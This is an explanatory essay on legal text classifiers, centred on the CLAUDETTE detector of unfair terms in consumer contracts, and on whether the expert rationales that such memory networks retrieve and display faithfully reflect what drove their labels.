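# Explaining legal text classifiers with reasons retrieved from a knowledge base, and whether the explanations are faithful

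## Legal classifiers, stored reasons and the meaning of a faithful explanation

A legal text classifier is a computer program that assigns a label to a piece of legal text. It learns to do this from examples that lawyers have labelled by hand, rather than from rules written by its makers. A learning algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers so that its labels match the lawyers' as often as possible. The program can then label texts that no lawyer has looked at. Researchers have trained such classifiers to find the arguments in a judgment, predict how a court will decide, and check contracts and privacy policies against consumer law.

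Some classifiers also show a reason for each label, and a few take it from a knowledge base, a collection that legal experts wrote beforehand. Each sentence in the knowledge base that gives a reason for a label is called a rationale. A user who sees a rationale beside a label will naturally assume that the classifier used it to choose the label, but the classifier may not have done so.

### Unfair terms in consumer contracts

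The best-developed example deals with terms of service, the standard contracts that people accept when they open an account online. European Union law on such contracts comes from *Council Directive 93/13/EEC* (1993). Under Article 3, a term that the parties did not negotiate individually is unfair if it goes against good faith and tilts the contract's rights and duties heavily against the consumer. A term always counts as not negotiated if the business drafted it in advance and the consumer therefore could not influence it, which covers practically everything in a website's terms. The test does not apply to the main subject matter of the contract or the adequacy of the price, as long as the wording is plain.

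An annex to the directive gives a non-exhaustive list of terms that may be unfair. It includes terms that let a business end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice (unless it has serious grounds), change the contract on its own without a valid reason stated in the contract, or force disputes into arbitration not covered by legal provisions. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract remains binding if it can continue without that term. Article 7 also lets consumer organisations challenge terms that businesses write for general use, without waiting for an individual consumer to sue.

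Few people read these contracts. *CLAUDETTE* (2018), which presents an early machine-learning detector of "potentially unfair" clauses, points out that those who do can only accept the terms or go without the service. The word "potentially" is needed because, under Article 4 of the directive, unfairness depends on the nature of the service, all the circumstances in which the parties concluded the contract, and the contract's other terms. A program that reads one sentence at a time has none of this information. It can still flag suspicious clauses, which is useful to a consumer organisation with a small staff and thousands of contracts to watch.

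*Memory networks for consumer protection* (Ruggeri, Lagioia and colleagues, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a detector that finds a unilateral termination clause "with 98.8 percent confidence". This figure is the program's own score for how well the clause fits the category, and it does not show what is wrong with the clause. In the paper's corpus, DeviantArt reserved the right to terminate or suspend accounts that had been inactive for an extended period, while Academia.edu reserved the right to end its service and its terms "at any time and without prior notice". Both are unilateral termination clauses, but the legal experts who annotated them faulted the first for letting the company close dormant accounts and the second for offering the user neither grounds nor notice. A lawyer who has to redraft such a clause, or an organisation that wants to challenge it in court, needs to know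 which fault it has.

### Three ways to explain a label

One way to supply the missing reason is to highlight the words of the clause that counted most towards the label. A highlight shows readers where to look but doesn't explain the legal point. Highlighting also works poorly when the problem is an omission. The Academia.edu clause, for example, is flawed partly because it gives no grounds for termination, and missing text can't be highlighted.

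Another way is to have a language model write a reason in free text. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) describes INACIA, a Brazilian system in which a language model sorts cases into "grounded in law", "not grounded in law" and "inconclusive" and then, on instruction, gives reasons for its choice. Free text can mention anything, including an omission, but nobody has checked it before the user sees it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) considers a separate generator trained on explanations that people wrote. The generator learns to produce what a person would have written, with no guarantee that this matches what the classifier did.

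The remaining option is to retrieve a stored reason. Experts write the rationales once, and the system picks the ones that fit each clause. The wording is fixed and a lawyer has approved it, and a rationale can describe an omission as easily as anything else. However, the system can never give a reason that the experts did not think of.

To find a rationale for a clause, a neural network first turns each text into a long list of numbers, called its embedding. The network is trained to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. For example, "we may close your account whenever we like" and "the provider can terminate access at its discretion" have no words in common, but a good embedding places them close together. A similarity score expresses how close two embeddings are as a single number. Some systems calculate it with a fixed formula, such as one based on the angle between the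 two lists when they are treated as arrows in space, and others train a small network to produce it. The system then scores the clause against every stored text and retrieves the one with the highest score, or all those above some threshold.

However, a text that is similar in meaning to a query may not be the legally correct one to retrieve. De Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, gives an example from the Brazilian constitution, whose list of social rights has included housing only since 2000. If someone asks whether that right existed in 1999, a search by similarity alone has no principled way to choose the version in force at the time, because the successive versions of the article share most of their wording and their embeddings nearly coincide. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with rationales for unfair clauses. A clause that promises thirty days' notice and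 one that promises none can be almost identical in wording, but the rationale about missing notice applies only to the second.

### Correct, plausible, faithful

Suppose a classifier labels the Academia.edu clause unfair and displays the rationale that the provider may terminate without notice. We can ask three questions about this rationale, and their answers are independent.

The rationale is correct if experts linked it to the clause, as they did here. Correctness depends on the clause and the law, not on the model. The rationale is plausible if it convinces the reader. It is faithful if it describes what drove the model's prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg describe faithfulness as how accurately an explanation "reflects the true reasoning process of the model".

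The same clause shows how these properties differ. The collection also includes a rationale for clauses that allow termination for any reason. Most lay readers would probably accept it for a clause that lets Academia.edu act "at its sole discretion", but the experts did not link it to this clause, so it is plausible but incorrect. If the network's output had depended on the rationale about dormant accounts, displaying that rationale would be faithful, even though it would be wrong for this clause and would convince nobody.

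A rationale can be correct and plausible even when the model relied on something else, which makes the explanation misleading. Suppose the words "at its sole discretion" appeared mostly in unfair clauses during training, and the network learned to raise its score whenever they occur. A separate comparison then matches the clause to the no-notice rationale and displays it. An expert would approve of the rationale and the user would be satisfied with it, but deleting it from the knowledge base would not change the label. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe the same problem in language models that cite documents, where a cited document can support an answer that the model did not base on it.

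The detector could now miss a clause that drops the phrase "sole discretion" but still lets the company terminate without notice. It could also wrongly flag a clause that keeps the phrase but promises sixty days' notice. Someone who believed the displayed rationale would have predicted the opposite result in both cases.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting explanations, because anyone who understood the model would not need an explanation. Agreement with human-provided answers does not measure faithfulness either, because those answers reflect what the model should have done. If a system displays the experts' own rationale for nine clauses out of ten, that result measures correctness, but the explanations may still be unfaithful.

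Showing that users make better decisions with the explanations than without them also does not help establish that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the highlighted punctuation would alert them to wrong answers, but every highlight would misrepresent how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg also think that developers' claims that a model is interpretable by design still need testing.

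A test that interferes with the model can count as evidence of faithfulness. If an explanation identifies part of the input as decisive, researchers can erase that part and see whether the prediction changes. For stored reasons, they can change, remove or add a rationale in the knowledge base and see whether the label changes. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation to pass such tests on every input, because an explanation simplifies what it explains and must lose something. They would prefer that researchers measure how faithful a method is, for which tasks and on which inputs, rather than label it faithful or unfaithful.

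### Whether law needs the cause

A lawyer might answer that concern about the model's internal workings is misplaced. A judge's opinion justifies the ruling without reporting the hunch, the memory of an earlier case or the bad mood that may have led to it. A higher court examines whether the stated reasons support the result, not what went on in the judge's mind.

Much of the recent literature tends to distinguish explaining a decision from justifying it. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, separate explanations, which describe how a decision came about, from justifications, which offer reasons meant to make it acceptable to the people it affects. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) attributes to Henin and Le Métayer the view that the two differ in kind and that explainability alone cannot make an algorithmic decision legitimate.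 De Martim points to the duty of courts to state reasons, which the Brazilian constitution enforces by making unreasoned judicial decisions void. De Martim concludes that explaining a model's behaviour after the fact is not enough for legal use, because a user also has to know which official acts give the answer its legal force. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that in American administrative law, the legality of a decision depends on the reasons that accompany it.

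On this view, a stored rationale is good enough if it is correct. The view has some merit for unfair terms, because a consumer organisation that goes to court will argue from the clause and the directive, and a correct rationale gives it the outline of an argument even if the network did not use the rationale. Ruggeri and colleagues defend their rationales partly on these grounds, as explanations that suit a dialogue with consumers and lawyers better than an account of particular connections in the network. They also write that rationales go "in the direction of causal explanations", which is true only in the sense that a rationale can give the cause of the unfairness. The absence of notice may well make the clause unfair, but it does not follow that this absence, or the sentence about it, made the network output the label.

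The comparison with judges is also imperfect because a judge's stated reasons have consequences. A higher court can overturn the ruling because of them, and lawyers will quote them in later cases. A classifier's displayed rationale doesn't constrain its later decisions unless it affects the output. The program can show missing notice as the reason for flagging one company's contract and later pass another company's contract with the same defect.

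People who want to challenge a system's output have the most direct need to know what caused it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. They discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and applied for low-skill service jobs. His case rested on the complaint that a hiring algorithm used personality tests with no bearing on the work. The complaint depends on it being true that the algorithm would have given Behm an interview if his test results had been better. If that is not true, they see no way to build the case. They add that a company may have an interest in hiding its errors and, if it can choose among several explanations, may hand over the one that suits it. A knowledge base full of respectable legal reasons would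 make it easy for a company to find such an explanation.

Huang and Grote, however, accept that a true statement about what would have changed the outcome can be enough, and one can establish this by varying the input, without opening up the model. This narrows the disagreement considerably. Users of a clause detector have little use for the network's arithmetic, but they do need to know whether the label would have been different if the clause had provided for notice. They need this most when the detector misses an unfair clause, because then there is no rationale to check. Users can guess where the misses will be only if they have some knowledge of what drives the labels.

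The EU's Court of Justice considered a related demand in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, 2025), a case about credit scoring. A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information the scoring company later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. The Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, mainly so that she could express her view and contest the decision. Telling her how far different data would have led to a different result might satisfy this right, but handing over a complex formula would not.

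The ruling interprets the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, and its words "actually applied" seem to require a faithful explanation. It applies only to decisions that are solely automated, use a person's data, and have legal or similarly serious effects on that person. A program that flags clauses in a company's standard contract makes no such decision. Metikoš and van Domselaar note that the EU's AI Act contains a broader right to an explanation, which also covers systems that only assist a judge. Even under that Act, they treat how faithful the explanation must be, and whether a plausible approximation would be enough, as an open and partly moral question.

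## The CLAUDETTE collection of reasons why a contract clause is unfair

The rationales for the DeviantArt and Academia.edu clauses come from a knowledge base that lawyers and computer scientists built for the CLAUDETTE detector. *Detecting and explaining unfairness in consumer contracts through memory networks* (Ruggeri, Lagioia and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of how the knowledge base was made. To check whether a system displayed the correct reason for a clause, researchers compare that reason with the rationales the experts linked to the clause.

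### The contracts and the categories

The original CLAUDETTE corpus contained 50 contracts. Ruggeri and colleagues doubled it to 100, choosing services for their global relevance, number of users and age. The larger corpus includes contracts from Amazon, Netflix, Tinder and Pokémon GO. Four legal experts collected and read the contracts over eighteen months. They marked 2,346 of the 21,063 sentences (11.1 percent) as containing a potentially or clearly unfair clause. For example, a clause that lets a company delete a user's content under stated conditions is potentially unfair, while one that lets it do so at its full discretion or without notice is clearly unfair.

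The experts had sorted unfair clauses into eight categories, but they wrote lists of rationales for only five. The team left out the other three, which cover clauses that send disputes to courts outside the consumer's country, clauses that apply a foreign law, and clauses that treat mere use of the service as acceptance of the contract. Detectors already found these easily, and nearly all the clauses in each category had the same rationale. Leaving them out makes sense in an experiment on retrieval, which needs more than one reason to choose from. A working tool could attach a fixed sentence to each of these categories.

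For the other five, the experts wrote the following numbers of rationales:

| Category | Unfair clauses | Contracts with such clauses | Rationales | Extract from one rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limitation of liability | 629 | 98 | 19 | "not liable for gross negligence" |
| Unilateral termination | 420 | 93 | 28 | "left dormant for a prescribed time" |
| Unilateral change | 344 | 97 | 7 | "with no notice to the consumer" |
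| Content removal | 216 | 83 | 17 | "without the possibility to retrieve such content" |
| Arbitration | 106 | 43 | 8 | "an arbitrator instead of a judge or jury" |

The lists of rationales differ in how finely they divide their subject. The list for unilateral change has one rationale for every 49 unfair clauses, while the list for termination has one for every 15. One termination rationale covers users who violate their parole, and a network probably has few examples of that to learn from. A single unilateral change rationale, on the other hand, fits 84 percent of the unfair clauses of that type.

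### Two experts, two lists

The team had begun with liability clauses alone, in *Deep Learning for Detecting and Explaining Unfairness in Consumer Contracts* (Lagioia, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2019). Two legal experts worked independently. One wrote 5 broad rationales and the other wrote 16 narrower ones. The team put all 21 into the same knowledge base, although both lists had entries for personal injury, malware and the acts of third parties.

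The links between clauses and rationales can depend heavily on how an expert divides up the reasons. For example, a long liability clause from the dating service Badoo matched two rationales on the broad list and seven on the detailed one. Both counts are valid, but reproducing the experts' links is a different task for a system depending on which list it uses.

Ruggeri (2022) reports in the doctoral thesis *Towards Unstructured Knowledge Integration in Natural Language Processing* that the team later merged and refined the two lists because their wording overlapped. The merged list still has overlaps, and some affect the example that Ruggeri and colleagues work through in most detail.

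### The Box clause and its seven reasons

In August 2017, the terms of the file-storage company Box excluded nearly all liability that the law would allow it to exclude. The experts graded the clause potentially unfair and linked it to seven rationales. Each corresponds to particular words in the clause:

| Words in the clause | Identifier of the rationale | What the rationale covers |
|---|---|---|
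| "To the extent not prohibited by law" | extent | Excluding liability as far as the law permits |
| "direct, incidental, special, punitive, cover or consequential damages" | anydamage | Excluding broad categories of damage |
| "goodwill" | reputation | Excluding damage to reputation and goodwill |
| "content" | dataloss | Excluding loss of data |
| "lost profits, revenue" | ecoloss | Excluding economic loss |
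| "even if Box has been advised" | awareness | Excluding liability for damage the provider knew was possible |
| "under any theory of liability" | liabtheories | Excluding liability under contract, tort and other theories |

The experts did not link the clause to "anyloss", a rationale about broad categories of loss that mentions lost profits, lost data and loss of goodwill. A system that retrieved this rationale would get no credit, although few lawyers would object to it as a reason. In the 2019 pilot, the experts linked "anyloss" to the Badoo clause, which also listed lost data and lost profits. The pilot had no separate entry for economic loss, which may explain the difference.

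The answer key is lenient in another respect. Ruggeri and colleagues count the network's use of its memory as correct if it selects at least one of the linked rationales. For the Box clause, a random choice from the liability list would count as correct more than a third of the time.

The links also don't show which reason matters most. A clause from the fitness app Endomondo excluded liability for injuries, including those at a yoga class that a user had found through the app. The experts graded it clearly unfair and linked it to six rationales. Under their guidelines, excluding liability for physical injury is enough for that grade, whereas a phrase such as "to the maximum extent permitted by applicable law" supports only the milder grade. But the injury rationale is linked in the same way as the other five, so a system that retrieved only the rationale about the blanket phrase would pass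 the test even though it missed the most serious problem with the clause.

It is also unclear how reliably experts make these links. Liepiņa, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining potentially unfair clauses to the consumer with the CLAUDETTE tool*, write that legal experts "double-labelled" the contracts, which suggests that two people marked each one for unfairness. Neither that paper nor the one by Ruggeri and colleagues reports how often two experts chose the same rationales for the same clause. Without that figure, we can't tell whether a system that reproduces 80 percent of the links does as well as a second expert would.

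### Descriptions without objections

Most of the rationales describe what a clause does but not why the law objects to it. For example, one complete rationale is "The provider is not liable for any loss of data", which adds little to a clause that excludes liability for lost data. None of the 79 published rationales mentions the imbalance between the parties that makes a term unfair under the directive.

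The lawyers did have objections in mind. Ruggeri and colleagues explain that sudden termination harms consumers who have stored content with a service and need time to move it elsewhere. This argument would help someone draft a complaint, but the "no_notice" rationale leaves it out and records only that the company need not give notice or wait for a reasonable period.

The problem is worse when the power described seems reasonable. The content removal list includes removing material to obey a court order and removing it to protect personal safety. The termination list includes closing the account of a registered sex offender. It is hard to see why these reasons would make a clause unfair. They describe when a company claims a power, so the objection must be to something else, perhaps that the company alone decides whether those circumstances exist. Liepiņa and colleagues make an argument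 of this kind about termination after an alleged breach of contract, which they consider unfair especially when the consumer gets no explanation and cannot have the decision reviewed. The rationale their tool displays for such clauses includes neither point.

Descriptive wording does help retrieval. A sentence about lost data will have an embedding close to that of a clause about lost data, while a sentence about imbalance would match every unfair clause about equally well. Each entry in a knowledge base could therefore store two sentences: a description for matching, and an objection, with its legal source, for display. A lawyer would need to check only once per entry that the objection follows from the description. However, the network would never have processed the objection shown to the user, so its designers could not claim that the network had used it.

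### No reasons for fairness

The knowledge base has no rationales for fair clauses, so a user has nothing to check when the program wrongly passes an unfair one.

Most of the 18,717 sentences without an unfair clause need no explanation, since many merely define a term or describe the service. The lack of rationales for fairness matters for clauses that come close to being unfair. Under the experts' guidelines, arbitration is clearly fair if it is fully optional, but the collection has no rationale for this. The closest entry covers disputes that "may be submitted for arbitration, also on option of one of the parties", which is a reason for calling a clause unfair. A similarity search would probably retrieve it for a fair arbitration clause too. The network would then have to disregard the retrieved text and rely on the words of the clause to reach the right label.

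Ruggeri recognises part of this difficulty, noting that a network must learn when not to use the rationales because they apply only to a small part of the data. Adding a few rationales for fairness would give the network something to retrieve when the existing ones don't apply. For example, it could retrieve "The company gives thirty days' notice" instead of the rationale about missing notice. Users could also see which feature the network treated as making a clause fair, and object if the clause lacked it.

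### Overlapping and overloaded entries

The identifier "dataloss" appears twice in the published liability list. One entry covers the disclosure, damage, destruction or loss of data, and the other covers only its loss. When the experts linked the Box clause to "dataloss", they could have meant either. The experiments seem to have used only one of the two. Ruggeri and colleagues report that a baseline that always selects a single liability rationale uses 0.056 of the memory, which is 1/18, but the published list has 19 entries. They do not say which "dataloss" entry they kept.

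The list for unilateral change has a similar discrepancy. It contains seven rationales, but in one of the paper's examples a network selects eight, including "imbalance", which is not on the list. Liepiņa and colleagues also count eight, so "imbalance" may be left over from an earlier version. These errors are small, but they make it hard for an outsider to reconstruct which rationales a system looked up. A version number on each list and a unique identifier for each entry would have prevented the confusion.

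Overlaps in meaning are a bigger problem, because small, legally irrelevant differences in wording can decide which of two similar rationales the system ranks first. They also interfere with tests of faithfulness. Suppose a researcher deletes the rationale about economic loss to see whether the label of the Box clause changes. The network could still use "anyloss", so the label might stay the same even if the network had relied on the deleted rationale. To get a clear answer, the researcher would have to delete all the rationales that express the same reason.

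Other rationales combine several reasons in one entry. Liepiņa and colleagues link a termination clause from Goodreads, a book review website, to a long rationale about breach of contract. The clause refers to violations of "any provision of this Agreement", but the rationale also mentions users who cheat to improve their position in the service or make disallowed profits. A Goodreads user would have to work out which part applies. Ruggeri accepts in the thesis that some rationales from the pilot were too abstract or contained more than one reason, and that the experts should split or reword them.

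### What consumers saw

The public version of the tool let anyone paste in a contract. As Liepiņa and colleagues describe it, the program split the text into sentences, put the unfair ones in bold and labelled each with its category. Below that, it listed any rationales the network had used, each with a "confidence score" between 0 and 1.

Liepiņa and colleagues present the score as a guide to how relevant each reason is, but the network computes it by comparing the clause with the stored sentence. A consumer who sees 0.9 beside a reason could easily take it as a 90 percent chance that the reason would stand up in court, although nobody had measured that chance.

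They report no test with users, so there is no evidence that consumers understood the rationales or made better decisions because of them. The introduction to Ruggeri and colleagues' 2021 paper mentions an initial qualitative evaluation with domain experts, but the results contain only two worked examples and no expert judgments.

One of the tool's published explanations also raises doubts about how the rationales were matched to clauses. A clause from Oculus, which makes virtual-reality headsets, allows the company to revise its warnings and asks users to "review them periodically". Liepiņa and colleagues use two rationales to explain why the clause is unfair, that the company can make changes for any reason and that it can announce them merely by posting them online. Ruggeri and colleagues' published list also has a rationale for terms that make consumers responsible for checking regularly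 for updates, which fits the request to users better than either of those two.

### Choosing the reason before the label

The CLAUDETTE experts first decided that a clause was unfair and then linked it to rationales. The links therefore record what could justify the label, which may differ from what led the expert to choose it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024) proposes reversing the order. Annotators choose the guidelines that apply to each text from a list, without seeing the possible labels. A fixed table then converts each guideline into a label.

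In their notation, conventional annotation is a single function *f* that maps a text *x* to its labels. The new method uses two functions. The annotator supplies *h*, which maps *x* to a set of guidelines, and the researchers supply *r*, which maps each guideline to a label. Because the researchers write *r*, the step from reason to label can be inspected, and they can change the labels later without anyone rereading the texts. The annotator's choice of guidelines remains as opaque as before. For the CLAUDETTE rationales, *r* would map every entry to "unfair", and "fair" would mean that the annotator had chosen none.

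They tried the method on 200 sentences from English-language news, which annotators had to classify as subjective or objective using 12 guidelines. Two annotators assigned labels in the usual way and two chose guidelines. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. In two batches of 100 sentences, the first pair scored 54 and 62 on the labels. The second pair scored 46 and 58 on the labels that followed from their guidelines, but only 29 and 39 on the guidelines themselves. They chose different guidelines for 115 sentences, but 66 of those sentences still got the same label from both.

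This was a small study on a task outside law, and lawyers with a narrower list might agree more often. But it shows that annotators can agree well on labels and poorly on reasons, which makes the missing agreement figure for the CLAUDETTE links more of a concern. The method also takes about 150 minutes per batch instead of 60, which would be a serious burden for a corpus that already took four experts eighteen months.

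The same researchers argue that a correct label with the wrong guideline should count as an error. They trained a model on social media comments for which annotators had recorded the kind of sexism. Of the 788 comments that the model correctly flagged as sexist, it matched 423 to the wrong guideline, and a score based on labels alone would count all of these as correct.

They also used the 100 CLAUDETTE contracts to test whether the wording of the rationales helps a model choose among them. They trained two versions of LegalBERT, a language model for legal text. One treated each rationale as a category with no text, and the other read the rationale together with the clause. Reading the text raised the average score for finding the right rationales from 18 to 37 out of 100 for arbitration and from 10 to 20 for termination. For liability, the score rose only from 20 to 21, which was not statistically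 significant. The overlaps in the liability list may be one reason, although the experiment did not test this.

### Keeping the reasons up to date

A knowledge base of legal reasons also needs updating as the law changes. The experts always graded unilateral change clauses as potentially unfair because the EU's Court of Justice had not yet ruled on them. A judgment could establish that some of those clauses are clearly unfair and others fair. The published rationales have no dates and cite no legal articles or judgments, so a maintainer would have to work out from the wording alone which ones a new ruling affects.

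Ruggeri suggests using the network to find entries that need work. If experts often link a rationale to clauses but the network rarely uses it, the rationale may be poorly worded. This would be an easy way to list rationales for lawyers to review. Letting the network guide the rewording would be risky, though, because a rationale can become easier to retrieve by sounding more like a contract while expressing the legal point less accurately.

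*Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) describes a more systematic procedure, tried in medicine. A language model repeatedly analyses discrepancies in the labelling of disease names and lists their likely causes and possible remedies. In one version, a human expert checks the errors and revises the guidelines. A legal team could divide the work the same way, provided that the expert also considers whether the original label was wrong. Otherwise the guidelines would gradually adapt to mistakes in the data.

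*CancerGUIDE* (2025) uses a different method to record reasons. Its physicians traced lung cancer patients' notes through the decision tree of a published treatment guideline and wrote down each step in order. If the notes lacked the information for a recommendation, they stopped at the last step they could justify. Each case took 46.5 minutes on average. An annotator of contract clauses could similarly record whether the directive covers the term, then identify the defect and any safeguard elsewhere in the contract, and stop where the single sentence gives too little information. This would take far longer than choosing reasons from a list, but it would show which parts of the legal test the annotator had applied.

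## The memory network that consults the reasons before classifying a clause

A memory network is a neural network with a collection of stored texts. It compares its input with each stored text, mixes the texts in proportion to how well they match, and adds the mixture to its representation of the input. Researchers have often used such networks to answer questions about short stories. In an example from Ruggeri and colleagues, Joe picks up the milk in the kitchen, travels to the office, leaves the milk and goes to the bathroom. To work out where the milk is, the network has to find the sentences "Joe travelled to the office" and "Joe left the milk".

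Those two sentences explain the answer well because the question itself contains no clue to where the milk is. A contract clause, however, usually contains the words that make it unfair. In *Combining Transformers with Natural Language Explanations*, Ruggeri, Lippi and Torroni (2021) accept that classifying clauses does not strictly require the stored rationales in the way that answering questions requires stored facts. The network may therefore label a clause correctly without the rationales.

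### The pilot of 2019

Lagioia and colleagues built the first version for liability clauses only, with all 21 rationales from the two experts' lists in its memory. The network scored each rationale against the clause with a dot product, which multiplies two embeddings number by number and adds up the results. It converted the scores into weights and added the weighted average of the rationales' embeddings to the clause's embedding. It repeated these steps with the updated embedding, for six rounds in all, before labelling the clause.

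They tested it by ten-fold cross-validation. This means dividing the contracts into ten parts, or folds, and testing on each fold in turn after training on the others. Precision is the share of flagged clauses that the experts had also marked as unfair, and recall is the share of the experts' unfair clauses that the program flagged. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high. The averages over the ten folds, out of 100, were:

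| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (a network that reads words in order) | 37.55 | 88.93 | 51.51 |
| CNN (a network that looks for short word patterns) | 43.43 | 87.90 | 56.27 |
| Support vector machine (an older, simpler method) | 52.52 | 81.57 | 63.70 |
| Memory network | 68.36 | 84.31 | 64.33 |

Only the memory network had access to the rationales. Lagioia and colleagues take its lead over the other two neural networks as evidence that background knowledge is crucial to the task. But the support vector machine scored within a point of the memory network without any background knowledge.

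The memory network's F1 of 64 is also puzzling, because a precision of 68.36 and a recall of 84.31 would normally give about 75. Averaging over folds can produce such a gap if the results vary a lot between folds, but the gap is less than two points for the other three models. Either the memory network's results varied much more between folds than the others' did, or one of its figures is wrong.

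The rationale the network used most was one of the most general, about blanket phrases such as "to the fullest extent permissible by law". Lagioia and colleagues find it "very interesting" that the eight most used rationales account for over 45 percent of the cases the experts labelled, given that the network never saw the experts' links between clauses and rationales. However, if "cases" means those links, eight rationales picked at random would account for 38 percent of them on average, because eight is 38 percent of the list.

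### From clause to label

Ruggeri and colleagues published the full study online in 2021 and in print in 2022. It covers five categories of unfair clause. Each category has its own network, whose memory contains only the rationales for that category. Each network reads its memory once instead of six times.

For example, a clause from Duolingo, a language-learning app, denies users any refund if the company suspends or terminates their use of the service. In *Detecting and Explaining Unfairness in Consumer Contracts with Memory Networks*, a short workshop paper on the same experiments, Ruggeri, Lagioia and colleagues link this clause to two liability rationales, one covering limits on compensation and the other covering interruptions to the service.

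The network first computes an embedding *q* for the clause and an embedding mᵢ for each rationale, where *i* is the rationale's number in the list. Each embedding is the average of the embeddings of the words in the text. Averaging discards word order, and it also means that a single word such as "without" has little effect on the embedding of a long clause, even if the clause's fairness depends on that word.

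A small additional network then takes *q* and mᵢ and produces a similarity score, s(q, mᵢ), which can be any positive or negative number. A function called the sigmoid, written σ, turns the score into a slot weight between 0 and 1:

wᵢ = σ(s(q, mᵢ)), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A score of 0 gives a weight of 0.5, a score of 3 gives 0.95, and a score of −3 gives 0.05. For the Duolingo clause, the two linked rationales should have weights close to 1, and the others should have weights close to 0.

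Next, the network multiplies each rationale's embedding by its weight and adds up the results to get a summary, *c*:

c = Σ wᵢmᵢ

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers and the memory held three rationales, (2, 1), (0, 3) and (4, 0), with weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The summary would be their weighted sum, (2.2, 3.3). The network passes on only this sum, which other weights could also produce.

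The network then appends *c* to *q* to form one longer list of numbers, whereas the pilot added the two. A final classifier with 64 hidden units turns this list into a single number, called the logit, and another sigmoid converts the logit into an output between 0 and 1. In the simplest arrangement, the network classifies the clause as unfair if the output is above 0.5.

### Why the sigmoid replaced softmax

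The pilot calculated its weights with softmax, a function that divides a fixed total of 1 among the rationales:

wᵢ = e^s(q, mᵢ) / Σ e^s(q, mⱼ), where the sum runs over all the rationales

Suppose a sentence only gives the company's address, and all eight arbitration rationales get a score of −3. Softmax gives each of them a weight of 1/8, and would do the same if all the scores were +3, because it depends only on the differences between scores. The sigmoid gives each rationale a weight of about 0.05 when the scores are −3 and about 0.95 when they are +3.

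Softmax also makes each rationale's weight depend on the scores of the others. If two of the eight rationales score 3 and the rest score −3, softmax gives each of the two just under 0.5, whereas the sigmoid gives each 0.95. The sigmoid suits clauses like Duolingo's, to which more than one reason applies.

In the doctoral thesis, Ruggeri points out that softmax forces the network to use rationales for every clause, and that irrelevant ones may obscure crucial information in the clause. Every rationale explains why a clause is unfair, but most sentences in a contract are fair, so the network must be able to leave its memory almost unused. The sigmoid allows this because it can give every rationale a weight close to zero, though never exactly zero.

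### Weak and strong supervision

Under weak supervision, the network learns only from the labels, so giving a high weight to the right rationale reduces the training loss only when it improves the predicted label.

Strong supervision also makes use of the experts' links. Training penalises the network unless each linked rationale outweighs each of the others by a fixed margin, γ. For a linked rationale with weight w₊ and another rationale with weight w₋, the penalty is:

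max(0, γ − w₊ + w₋)

Ruggeri and colleagues set the margin at 0.5. If the linked rationale has a weight of 0.7 and the other has 0.4, the penalty is 0.5 − 0.7 + 0.4 = 0.2. The penalty falls to zero once the gap between the weights reaches 0.5, for example at 0.8 and 0.3.

The complete formula averages this penalty over all such pairs for a clause, and then over the clauses:

L = (1/N) Σₙ [1 / (|M₊| |M₋|)] Σ Σ max(0, γ − w₊ + w₋)

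Here *N* is the number of training examples, M₊ is the set of rationales that the experts linked to clause *n*, and M₋ is the set of the others. The vertical bars denote the number of rationales in a set. The Box clause, for example, has seven linked rationales out of the 18 in the memory, which leaves 11 others and makes 77 pairs. Training minimises the sum of this penalty and the usual penalty for wrong labels. A coefficient, which Ruggeri and colleagues tuned for each category, sets how much the rationales count relative to the labels.

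The penalty depends only on the slot weights. A network could satisfy it perfectly, with every linked rationale weighted 0.9 and every other rationale 0.1, and still have a final classifier that does not use the summary *c*. Strong supervision can therefore make the displayed rationales more correct without making them more faithful.

Strong supervision also raises the measured use of the memory almost by construction. Since no weight can be below 0, a linked rationale avoids the penalty only if its weight is at least 0.5. In their follow-up, Ruggeri, Lippi and Torroni count a rationale as used if its weight reaches 0.5. The 2021 study does not state a threshold, but it probably used the same one. Because strong supervision trains the model to use the memory, greater use is weak evidence that the rationales helped the model predict the labels.

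### The direct path

The network adds the summary to the clause's embedding instead of replacing it, so the clause's own text always reaches the final classifier. The slot weights therefore aren't enough to determine whether a rationale influenced the label.

Imagine two models that give identical slot weights for a clause and therefore display the same rationale. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the logit is just the sum of a contribution from the clause and a contribution from the memory:

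| | Clause | Memory | Logit | Output | Output without memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Model B | −0.5 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 0.89 | 0.38 |

Both models produce the same output for the clause and label it unfair. If we remove the memory, Model A's output barely changes, while Model B's falls below 0.5 and its label switches to fair. Only Model B relied on the rationale it displays. A user of the public CLAUDETTE tool, which lists the rationales with their weights, would see no difference between the two models.

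In the real network, the hidden units mix *q* and *c*, so their contributions don't separate this neatly. Researchers could still run the test without retraining by replacing *c* with zeros and recomputing the output. Ruggeri and colleagues do not report doing so. A designer could also remove the direct path, so that only the summary reaches the final classifier.

### How well the networks found unfair clauses

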